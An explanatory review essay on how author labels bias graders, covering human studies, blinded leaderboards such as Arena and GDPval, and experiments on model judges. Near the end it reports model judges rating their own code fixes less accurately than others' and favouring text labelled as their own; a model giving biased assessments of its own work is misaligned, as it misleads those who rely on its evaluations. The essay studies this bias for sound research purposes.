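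The bias is equally strong in all three rows, but it raises accuracy in the first and lowers it in the others. A preference for human answers would help on questions where the human writers are experts and the model often makes mistakes. It would lower accuracy where the model is more reliable, and many current models are very reliable on factual questions.

This calculation assumes that people follow the label equally often on easy and hard pairs. If they follow it mainly when they can't tell which answer is better, the label replaces guesses that would have been right about half the time. A true label would then help whenever the human answer is correct more than half the time. Measuring this would require a JudgeBench-style test with human graders split into groups that see no labels, true labels or swapped labels. None of the experiments with human and AI labels described here scored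 people against an answer key, so they don't show which row of the table is closest to real grading.

### A penalty for AI-written stories and poems

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). Participants usually rated one piece of creative writing instead of choosing between two. In the first experiment, each person read one of six poems by ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and the other half that it was by "a poet". Everyone rated the poem's quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it on scales from 1 to 7. Because the poems were the same in both groups, any systematic difference in ratings came from the label. Later experiments replaced "a poet" with "a participant in a prior study", which removed the suggestion that the human author was a professional.

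Across the experiments, people gave lower ratings when they believed an AI model had written or helped write the text. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports an average drop of 6.2%. In one experiment with 2,755 participants, however, the AI label significantly lowered enjoyment but not ratings of creativity or quality.

Raj and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the penalty:

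- **Changing the text.** They varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. Some combinations shrank the penalty, but not consistently from one experiment to the next.
- **Changing the task.** Asking people to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry made no significant difference.
- **Changing beliefs about AI.** Some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI. This did not significantly reduce the penalty either.
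- **Making the AI seem more human.** In one experiment with 864 participants, a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger.
- **Presenting the AI as a tool.** Readers also marked a text down when they learned that a person had written it with an AI tool.

Perceived authenticity seemed to explain much of the penalty statistically. People who believed an AI had written the text found it less authentic, and those who found it less authentic rated it lower. But the same people gave both ratings, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI poem might have marked it down on every question. The low authenticity rating would then be another sign of the dislike rather than its cause.

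These texts had no correct rating, and it is hard to see what a correct rating for enjoyment could be. A reader who enjoys a poem less after learning that a machine wrote it is not mistaken about their own enjoyment. However, if the purpose is to compare how well two systems write, hiding the label gives a cleaner comparison. The size of the penalty may also change. The first experiment took place in March 2023, and the University of Michigan notes that it is an open question whether the penalty will persist as AI writing becomes more common.

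### One manuscript under two names

Author labels can also influence expert graders, even when they assess technical work. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a real submission to a finance journal, written by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, but both worked at the same institute, so university prestige could not explain any difference in the reviews. Both men also helped run the experiment.

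The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript. Some invitations named Smith or Inoua, and the others named nobody. The most useful comparison is among reviewers who accepted an invitation that named nobody. They then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers couldn't identify the authors by searching for its title online.

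| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended minor revision or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name reduced the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with showing no name, and showing Inoua's raised it by about 17. Reviewers also answered six questions about the manuscript, including whether the data supported its conclusions. Compared with reviewers who saw no name, those who saw Smith's gave higher ratings on all six questions, and those who saw Inoua's gave significantly lower ratings on three, including the one about the data.

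Naming the author in the invitation also changed who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted despite seeing Inoua's name were more lenient than those who had received an anonymous invitation, which offset part of Inoua's disadvantage. The difference between naming Inoua throughout and hiding both names throughout was not statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. A journal that names authors from the start may therefore see a smaller penalty for unknown researchers than the table suggests.

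Huber and colleagues conclude that unbiased review requires at least hiding authors' names. Their experiment strongly supports this if "unbiased" means that the verdict should not depend on the name, but it does not show that reviewers who saw no name were more accurate. If the manuscript deserved a chance at revision, 77% of reviewers who saw Smith's name made the right recommendation, compared with 52% of those who saw no name. If it deserved rejection, 65% of those who saw Inoua's name were right, compared with 48% of those who saw no name.

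If a laureate's papers are better on average, the name gives reviewers some evidence about a paper they have limited time to check. But it is a weak reason to change their answer about whether the data support the conclusions, because both are in the manuscript. To test how the name affects reviewers' accuracy, researchers would need to give them many manuscripts with known errors and count how many errors they found under each name.

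A less striking label may have much less influence. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts whose labels varied the authors' country and university, and prestigious labels made little difference. But *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers at one computing conference who could see authors' names and affiliations were more likely than blinded reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. Reviewers may learn less from a university's name than from a Nobel laureate's, and people may also rate an abstract in a survey differently from a paper they are reviewing for a conference.

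### Clinical assessors who know the treatment

An assessor in a clinical trial who knows which patients received the new treatment can form the same kind of expectation as a grader who knows who wrote the work. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most outcomes required some judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's symptoms were.

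They compared the results using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it did not. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

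Suppose a blinded assessor records 30 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls. The odds ratio is about 0.43. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives about 0.27, roughly what an unblinded assessor would get by recording 22 failures in the treated group and the same 50 in the control group. In the actual trials, unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, with 35% fewer among treated patients (421 compared with 649) and 18% fewer among controls (563 compared with 686).

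A high rate of agreement between blinded and unblinded assessors can't rule out a serious bias. In the 12 trials with enough data, the two gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Across all the trials, changing the unblinded verdict for a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment effect. Many of the other disagreements cancelled out, but a small excess in the treatment's favour remained.

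Unblinded assessors were more favourable to the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials, and the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. The average gap was larger for highly subjective outcomes (ratio 0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93). This fits the idea that expectations matter most when the evidence leaves room for judgment, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues treat the blinded assessor's verdict as the reference. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of blinding, but the verdict is not an independent record of what happened to the patient. Blinded and unblinded assessors sometimes differed in profession or method as well as in what they knew. For example, a blinded assessor might work from photographs while an unblinded colleague examines the wound directly. If the blinded assessor then makes more random errors, the treated and control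 groups will look more alike. An effective treatment would then seem weaker than it is, and an accurate unblinded assessor would appear to exaggerate its effect. The researchers found no clear sign that such differences had affected their results, but with only 21 trials their estimates were imprecise.

Comparisons between separate trials are less consistent. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combines four studies that compared trials with and without blinded assessors. The average ratio was 1.01, which is almost no difference. Those studies mixed subjective and objective outcomes, which could hide an effect limited to the subjective ones. The trials also differed in many ways besides blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds that unblinded assessment may exaggerate benefits, but rates the evidence from separate trials as low in certainty, even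 for subjective outcomes alone. It rates the evidence from comparing two assessors within the same trial as moderate in certainty for yes-or-no outcomes.

An objective outcome such as death would provide a ground truth, but assessors' expectations would have little effect on how they recorded it, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no suitable trials with such outcomes. A better test of accuracy would use an outcome that assessors first judge by eye and that a later test can settle. For instance, blinded and unblinded assessors could judge from the same X-rays whether a fracture had healed, and researchers could compare both sets of judgments with a more precise scan.

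## Hiding model names from human voters and experts

Reviewers can be kinder to a manuscript when they know its author is famous, and people comparing AI answers could favor a famous model in the same way. Two well-known comparisons of AI models, Arena and OpenAI's GDPval, therefore hide the models' names. Arena collects votes from members of the public on any question they choose to ask, while GDPval has professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations.

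### Anonymous votes on Arena

Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities launched the site Chatbot Arena in 2023, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

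According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the rankings only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the leaderboard.

Even when model names are hidden, a model can reveal its identity by naming itself. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing the name of a model, such as Claude, or a company, such as OpenAI. The filter presumably also removes some innocent questions about those companies, and it can't catch a model that reveals its identity without using one of those names.

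Voters can continue the conversation after the site reveals the models' names. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site then draws two new anonymous models and gives both the winning answer as context. The voter knows which model wrote the earlier answer but not which models are writing the next ones. About 30% of votes between April and July 2025 came from these later rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did worse in them than in first rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. LMArena suggests that Gemini models work better with text from their own family. Alternatively, voters who had just chosen a Gemini answer may have preferred similar answers, and perhaps recognized them.

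Developers can also test unreleased models under codenames. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a public rank. A score earned under a codename stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over three million by the following year. Individual models now collect tens of thousands of votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had 72,099 in early September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Other platforms have copied the method for code completions and scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) applies it to data science reports.

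With so many votes, random error is small, but a bias shared by many voters would not average out. The top models are also very close. In IT之家's digest for 16 to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488. On the usual scale for Bradley–Terry ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, Carbon should win 51% of votes against Argon and 56% against Kimi K3. If the names were visible and 2% of voters always chose Argon over Carbon because they liked its maker, the two would tie. For Kimi K3 to tie with Carbon, about 10% of voters would have to favour it in this way. In the experiments with human and AI labels, between 5% and 37% of choices followed the label. Model names may have a weaker effect, but even a small one could reorder this leaderboard.

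### How well the voters agree with experts

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley re-grade a random sample of paired answers, each pairing GPT-4-Turbo with one of two weaker models. These experts didn't see the models' names either, and they checked the answers against outside sources, which took three to five minutes per pair.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Public agrees with expert 1 | Public agrees with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other | Expert 1 prefers GPT-4-Turbo | Expert 2 prefers GPT-4-Turbo |
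|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the public and the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Hiding a model's name removes one reason to misjudge its answer, but it doesn't make voters check the facts. Some disagreements were about matters of taste and had no right answer. IT之家 notes that the rankings reflect users' preferences and do not directly test ability.

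### Blind grading by professionals in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used slower graders and much longer tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. Each task requires a product such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main results compare each model's work with a human professional's. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

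To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0 if the human won and 0.5 for a tie. Two graders' agreement on a piece of work is then

$$1-|H_1-H_2|,$$

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. The average was 71%. That sounds respectable, but two graders who chose at random would score at least 50% on this measure, and more when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, for example, beat the human professional on only 12.5% of tasks. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of pairs. The study did find the highest agreement for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain this by how easily graders could tell the work apart, but the measure alone would produce some of the pattern.

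OpenAI also trained a model judge, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces the experts with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, hiding the source of each piece of work and balancing the order in which the pieces are shown.

### Recognizing a model by its style

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that because Arena's votes are blind, people cannot judge a model by its reputation. That holds only if they can't tell which model they are reading. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their comparisons as blind as possible but warn that experts may still have inferred the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not alter style or content, so an expert could have received work in which Grok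 named itself, the kind of disclosure Arena's filter is meant to catch.

Neither study reports how often graders guessed the source correctly. Chiang and colleagues deal only with explicit names, and Patwardhan and colleagues raise the problem of style but do not measure it.

Software can identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a program trained on texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek identified the source of 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% by guessing. With four sizes of the same model, Qwen 2.5, it got only 59.8% right, compared with 25% by guessing. Smith et al. (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, also found that models differ noticeably in vocabulary, even when they follow the same instruction.

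People haven't studied thousands of labelled examples, so we can infer little about the average voter from these figures. Most studies of people test whether they can tell humans from machines, and the results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues' workers did little better than chance, whereas 80.1% of participants in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) identified the chatbot's passage more than half the time. For GDPval, telling humans from machines matters most, because a grader who dislikes AI work needs only to spot the human piece to favour it.

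One response is to disguise the style. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which models rank one another's answers, removes telltale formatting and wording where possible. This is a problem when style is part of what is being graded. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs in GDPval contained stray black squares, which might have helped a grader recognize the model but were also a defect. Removing them would have hidden the model's identity better, but it would also have given GPT-5 credit for cleaner work than it produced.

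Graders who aren't told which model wrote an answer may therefore still know, or think they know. Hiding the name is still worthwhile, because a model's reputation can then sway only the people who recognize it. If a third of voters who know which model they are grading vote by reputation, and only a fifth recognize it with the name hidden, about 7% of votes would be affected instead of 33%. Some preferences don't depend on the name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), most of the model judges' preference for their own answers was present with the names hidden.

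### The case for showing the name

The best argument against hiding names is that a model's record is evidence about its answers. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 60%, independently of each other, and a grader knows that exactly one of their two answers is right. The probability that A is right and B wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds are 6 to 1 in A's favour, so a grader who picks A without reading either answer will be right 86% of the time.

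Reading the answers may not improve on choosing by the models' record. If the record gives odds of 6 to 1 for A, and a blind grader who is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) prefers B, the combined odds are still 2 to 1 for A. Someone who weighed both correctly would pick A whichever answer the grader preferred. A grader who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and should overrule the record when the two disagree. The name is therefore most useful to people who can't judge the answers well themselves.

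Arena's data contain a case like this. A voter who ignored the answers and always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with each expert more often than the public did. On the Llama battles, for example, this voter would have agreed with the first expert 89.4% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the public. (The voter's true figures would be somewhat lower if the preference rates they come from count a tie as half a win.) The rule works here because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both opponents. It would be nearly useless for choosing between the models at the top of the current leaderboard.

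Such grades repeat what the graders already believed about A, so they can't test that belief. If an update lowers A's accuracy to 60%, the same as B's, the graders still go by A's old record.

| | A right 90% of the time | A right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A by name: correct verdicts | 86% | 50% |
| Picks A by name: wins for A | 100% | 100% |
| Blind, right 75% of the time: correct verdicts | 75% | 75% |
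| Blind, right 75% of the time: wins for A | 68% | 50% |

The grader who goes by the name is more accurate than the blind grader until A gets worse. After that, this grader does no better than chance, but A still wins every comparison, so the scores don't reveal the change. With the blind grader, A's share of wins falls as soon as A gets worse. A new model has no record, so the grader who goes by the name would pick A over it however good its answers were. If the resulting scores then became part of each model's record, every round of grading would seem to support the grader's original belief.

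A model's track record can also be too general to help with a particular question. In GDPval, GPT-5 did better on plain text and Claude Opus 4.1 did better on files such as slides and spreadsheets, so knowing which model was better overall could lead a grader to choose the wrong one.

Leaderboards and benchmarks should hide model names from voters and experts, because their purpose is to find out how good the models are. Readers can still combine a blind score with the model's record afterwards, but they can't easily remove the record's influence from a score that already includes it. It makes sense to also consider the names when someone needs a correct verdict on one pair, such as a patient deciding which of two models' medical advice to follow.

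Neither Arena nor GDPval has reported a comparison of named and anonymous grading against ground truth. Arena's votes on named models can't provide one, because visitors choose which models to compare and most of their questions have no answer key. GDPval's grades can't either, because its standard is the experts' own preference. The JudgeBench-style test suggested above for human and AI labels would also work for model names if it included some models that had recently become better or worse than their reputation, because those are the models whose names are likely to mislead graders.

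## Model judges shown an author label

Unlike a person, a model judge has no memory between separate calls, so an experimenter can have it grade the same text under every label and see which grades change.

### Human and AI labels

The simplest experiments label a text as written by a person or by a machine. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight model judges rate the trustworthiness of answers to 150 health questions on a 5-point scale. The answers came from human professionals and GPT-4o, and were presented both as "Human Authored" and as "AI-Generated". All eight judges gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

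Forty people did the same task, but nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Their ratings averaged 3.80 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. Yet both the people and the models rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals' answers when the label was the same. The people rated GPT-4o's answers 0.25 points higher when all the answers had the human label, but only 0.11 points higher when the labels were true.

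Results for fiction are similar. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026), four models filled in 3,600 questionnaires about three short stories, all written by ChatGPT. The models rated the same stories lower when they were labelled as written by an AI than when they were labelled as written by a person or by a person working with AI. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary styles, labels shifted model judges' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7.

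Labels influenced choices between factual answers less than choices between short stories. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped human and AI labels, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 6 percentage points for answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and by 16 for short stories. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 7 and 25. An "expert" label had more effect than a "human" one. When each was paired with "unknown source", GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points for "expert" and 7 for "human".

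### "Your own" and "another model"

If a judge gives high marks to text labelled as its own, the cause could be the label or the familiar style of the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a possible cause by having models choose story constraints instead of writing stories. Ten models received a list of 200 one-sentence constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times. The models then judged the 300 selections on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on one another, and whether they seemed likely to lead to a story worth telling.

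The selections still differed from model to model. A simple program that compared each selection with the others identified its source 50.7% of the time, versus 10% by guessing.

For the label experiment, Chae and colleagues first found pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, one its own and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with a label crediting "another language model". This gives four combinations of true source and stated source:

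| True source | Label: "your own" | Label: "another model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The false labels separate the effect of the label from the effect of the selection. Within each row, where only the label changes, the score changes by 0.42 or 0.43 points, but it barely changes within each column, where only the true source changes. An experiment with only true labels would have produced just the 4.92 and the 4.48, and the gap of 0.44 points could have come from the label, the selection or both.

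Chae and colleagues paired selections that the judge had scored alike, so the tiny difference within columns shows that the matching worked. A difference in quality therefore can't explain the label effect. The tiny difference doesn't show that judges have no preference between their own work and others'.

All ten judges gave higher scores when the author label was "your own". The table shows how much each label changed a judge's average score compared with no label.

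| Judge | "Your own" | "Another model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
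| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges gave higher scores under one label and lower scores under the other than they did with no label, which is why Chae and colleagues call the bias bidirectional. The gap between the two labelled scores is more reliable than its split into a bonus and a penalty, because only the labelled prompts included the information that the constraints had been chosen as the most useful for a story. That information could have raised or lowered both labelled scores together.

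Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections, partly because some of them had made good selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for how severe each judge was and how good each model's selections were, and estimated self-preference at 0.18 points across all ten judges. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores.

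Dropping two judges after seeing their scores is a little risky, so Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten, letting the effect vary by judge. The average was still 0.18, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so it was not statistically significant. The effect varied a lot between judges (standard deviation 0.41), so individual judges may favour or mark down their own selections even though the group shows no clear tendency. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a flaw in the usual experiments inflates measured self-preference, though the evidence from tasks with correct answers is a separate matter.

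The label effect also appeared in full-length prose. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used another model to even out the style. On a 10-point scale, "your own" labels raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label's effect evidently depends on the criterion. Perhaps the judges treat ideas labeled as their own as bolder and therefore harder to carry out, but the experiment can't test that.

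### Labels that name a model

When a label gives a real model name, a judge can be influenced by that model's reputation as well as by whose work it is. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post for ten titles. The same three models then chose the best post for each title, with no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels. The table shows how often two of the judges chose the post they had written.

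| Label on the judge's own post | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Its true author | 60% | 11.3% |
| A rival with a good reputation | 54.2% (labelled ChatGPT) | 51.4% (labelled Claude) |
| Gemini, when Claude wrote it | 18.5% | n/a |

Gemini chose its own posts more than four times as often when they were labelled "Claude" as when they were labelled "Gemini". Claude's posts also did worse when labelled "Gemini". This looks much more like a response to reputation than a preference for the judge's own work. Saraf and colleagues write that judges in one false-label condition favoured posts they believed to be their own, but in two of their main examples from that condition, Gemini favoured posts labelled "Claude" and Claude favoured posts labelled "ChatGPT".

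False labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points but the quality ratings by no more than 12. Votes can swing further because a small difference in perceived quality is enough to change which post comes first. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten titles and no significance tests. Newer models may also rate one another differently.

### A different filename

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested a much less conspicuous label, a name in the filename. He used four of his own unpublished documents: an article about junior chess, a teaching assignment, a book extract and an exam answer in economics. The filename was either "Document.md" or the same with "from" and a name added: Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Each model judged every document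 152 times under every filename, for a total of 10,944 gradings.

Popov reports differences between groups of filenames. From these, one can calculate how much each kind of name changed the average score, compared with plain "Document.md":

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Judge's own family | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
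| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

The larger average shifts were between 0.1 and 0.3 points. Judges did not consistently give higher scores to documents labeled with their own family's name. Gemini scored documents with its own name 0.05 points higher than those with a rival's name, while GPT and Claude scored documents with their own names 0.04 and 0.10 points lower.

The table shows that Claude gave AI names about the same scores as the name Sergey, and gave both higher scores than the plain filename. Popov concludes that Claude on average prefers AI labels to human ones, but his comparison group combines Sergey with the filename, which lowers that group's average.

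### When opposite biases cancel out

The small averages conceal much larger shifts within single documents. The biggest difference between any two filenames on the same document was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude. Claude's own-family results show how these shifts can disappear from an average:

| Document | Claude's score with its own name, minus its score with rivals' names |
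|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.75 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Chess article | −0.49 |
| Book extract | −0.56 |
| Average | −0.10 |

The filename had almost no effect on the average score, but it changed the scores of individual documents. With Claude's name in the filename, the exam answer gained three quarters of a point and the book extract lost more than half a point. These are large changes on Claude's scale, where the average scores of the best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart. If a journal accepted work above a fixed score, the filename could get one document accepted and another rejected.

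Repeated grading wouldn't remove this bias, just as it doesn't make a harsh judge less harsh. Correcting for the average bias wouldn't help much either, because adding 0.10 points to every document with Claude's name would only slightly reduce the book extract's penalty and would increase the exam answer's advantage to 0.85.

A small average shift can also come from a few large changes. Claude gave one of three scores (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies. If one grading in ten rises a full point, from 3.5 to 4.5, and the rest don't change, the average rises by only 0.1.

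Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average and hide a bias against a group of people. The University of Zurich article *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that language models are strongly biased against Chinese authorship. In Popov's experiment, Gemini's scores averaged only 0.05 points lower for "Chen" than for "Sergey", but the book extract scored 0.35 points lower under Chen's name and the exam answer scored 0.24 points higher.

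Four documents by one author are a narrow sample, so Popov ran a second study with 90 texts. The same three models each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, and each then graded all 90 texts 12 times under eight filenames. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names. Gemini scored texts written by its own family 0.16 points higher under the family's name than under rival names. For GPT and Claude, that difference was only 0.02 points.

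Popov also calculated how much of the variation caused by filenames was the same for every text. The share was about 63% for GPT and Gemini but 18% for Claude, so for Claude most of the filename's effect depended on the text. The shares estimated from the four human documents were similar: 57% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 19% for Claude.

These numbers may not apply to files that people upload in the usual way. The service Popov used removed filenames, so he put them in the prompt as text. In a small check with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Claude's average from 3.56 to 4.25 under this original method, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 with uploaded files and a different set-up.

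### Looking for the bias in a judge's reasons

A judge's explanations are a poor guide to whether labels affected its choices. The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested almost never mentioned human and AI labels, and they mentioned other labels inconsistently. When labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations for Reddit answers but only 5% for short stories. Swapping the dates shifted its choices by similar amounts, 32 percentage points for Reddit answers and 29 for short stories.

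A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned labels giving the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the Reddit answers, yet swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Someone who searched the explanations for signs of bias would have flagged the ethnicity labels and missed that the dates on the stories affected its choices.

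Sun and colleagues measured how much attention (the calculation that PINE modifies) went to each part of the prompt when a model produced its rating. In six open models, each word or word-piece in the label received more attention on average than each one in the health answer. The difference was greater for human labels than for AI labels. Eye-tracking showed that the people in the study also looked at human labels more than AI labels.

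This doesn't prove that attention to the label caused the higher ratings, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced the label with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]", it drew more attention than either real label, so a short, isolated phrase may attract attention whatever it means. The models' uncertainty was more closely related to the label's meaning. The models spread their probabilities more widely across the five possible ratings under the AI label than under the human label, while the placeholder gave results similar to the human label. The clearest evidence of bias is still that the rating changes when only the label does.

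### Did the labels make verdicts less accurate?

Chae and colleagues, Popov, Saraf and colleagues, Marioriyad and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues measured how labels affect grades, but none checked the grades against correct answers. Story constraints and writing quality have no answer key, but experts could have checked the Reddit explanations and the health advice for errors to see whether labels led judges to prefer less accurate answers.

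In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 participants to rate the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional, so the task had a known right answer. Each participant saw the same kind of author label on every comment, or no label.

| Label | People's average rating of comments with a fallacy |
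|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label hardly changed their ratings. People rated sound comments about 1.4 points above flawed ones without a label, but only about half a point above them with the human label. Here the label made people worse at the task because it led them to overlook bad reasoning.

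GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much more stable. The label did not significantly change how well they separated sound comments from flawed ones. The choice of model mattered more than the label. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above flawed ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT and 0.66 for Claude. Hiding the author would have helped the human graders considerably but done little for the models' accuracy.

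In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code to fix software problems and then rate its correctness, which could be checked with tests. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered more. When the code was in the user's message in a new conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen failed one 99% of the time (counting ties as half). This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's own earlier reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

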